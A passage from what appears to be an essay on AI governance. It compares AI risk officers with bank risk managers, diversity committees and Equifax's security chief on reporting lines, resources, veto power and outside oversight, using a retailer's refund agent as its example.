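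The evidence for the reporting line itself comes from 13 banks and a few cases like Equifax. It seems sensible for a risk officer to be able to reach the board without the chief executive's permission, but the 24-point advantage that Aebi and colleagues found can't be used to estimate how much an AI company would gain.

Some indirect evidence suggests that resources matter. Committees that met often did better than committees that merely existed, and the diversity staff in Kalev and colleagues' study worked on the problem full time. None of these studies counted the testers or engineers a risk officer had, though that number may matter more for a technical control than for a hiring policy.

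The authority to stop an activity has the least direct evidence, although experts often recommend it. The bank studies did not record whether a risk officer could veto a trade, and used rank or pay as a proxy. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Keys and colleagues (2009), who found fewer mortgage defaults at lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of executive pay. A well-paid risk manager probably has more power, but might also be better at the job. Schmitt's claim that an AI chief needs formal decision rights is therefore largely untested, even in industries where comparable roles are much older.

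### How similar AI risk is

Banks have far better data on their losses than the retailer, where serious frauds are too rare to be as informative. A bank's share price changes every trading day, so Ellul and Yerramilli could measure its risk every year. Banks still did not avoid the 2008 crisis, and one explanation is that they judged risk from past losses and neglected events that seemed unlikely. Mikes describes risk departments that distrust such measurements and instead give senior managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging risks. That approach may suit AI better, although a chief executive can dismiss a scenario more easily than a number.

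People in older risk roles could also use established controls. A bank can limit the size of a trader's position, and a security team can install a patch that the software's maker has already tested. Some AI controls are just as familiar, such as the retailer's payment cap, which works like a trading limit. A risk officer with the authority to impose that cap should be about as useful as one at a bank. Prompt injection has no equivalent patch, so an AI risk officer may have the budget, the veto and a direct line to the board and still not know what to build. In that case, the officer's most valuable power is probably to delay the launch or restrict what the agent can do.

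Banks' risks can also change quickly. Ellul and Yerramilli note that traders can alter them faster than even a sophisticated risk team can follow. But a trader's new position at least appears in the bank's records, whereas a supplier's model update may change how the retailer's agent handles complaints without anyone at the retailer having changed anything.

AI also involves more departments than mortgage lending does. The refund agent involves customer service, payments, security and an outside developer, so its risk officer will depend on people with four different bosses, much as Equifax's security chief did. This may favor the sort of committee Kalev and colleagues studied. Its members could take a solution back to their own departments and carry it out, though the committee would still need one person accountable for the result.

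The largest difference between these older roles and AI risk officers may be outside oversight. Bank supervisors inspect risk departments, and federal contractors had to account to the government for their hiring, but most firms that use AI have no outside inspector who reviews their AI risk officer's work. The older roles produced mixed results even with oversight, so an AI risk officer without it will probably find it harder to get controls built.
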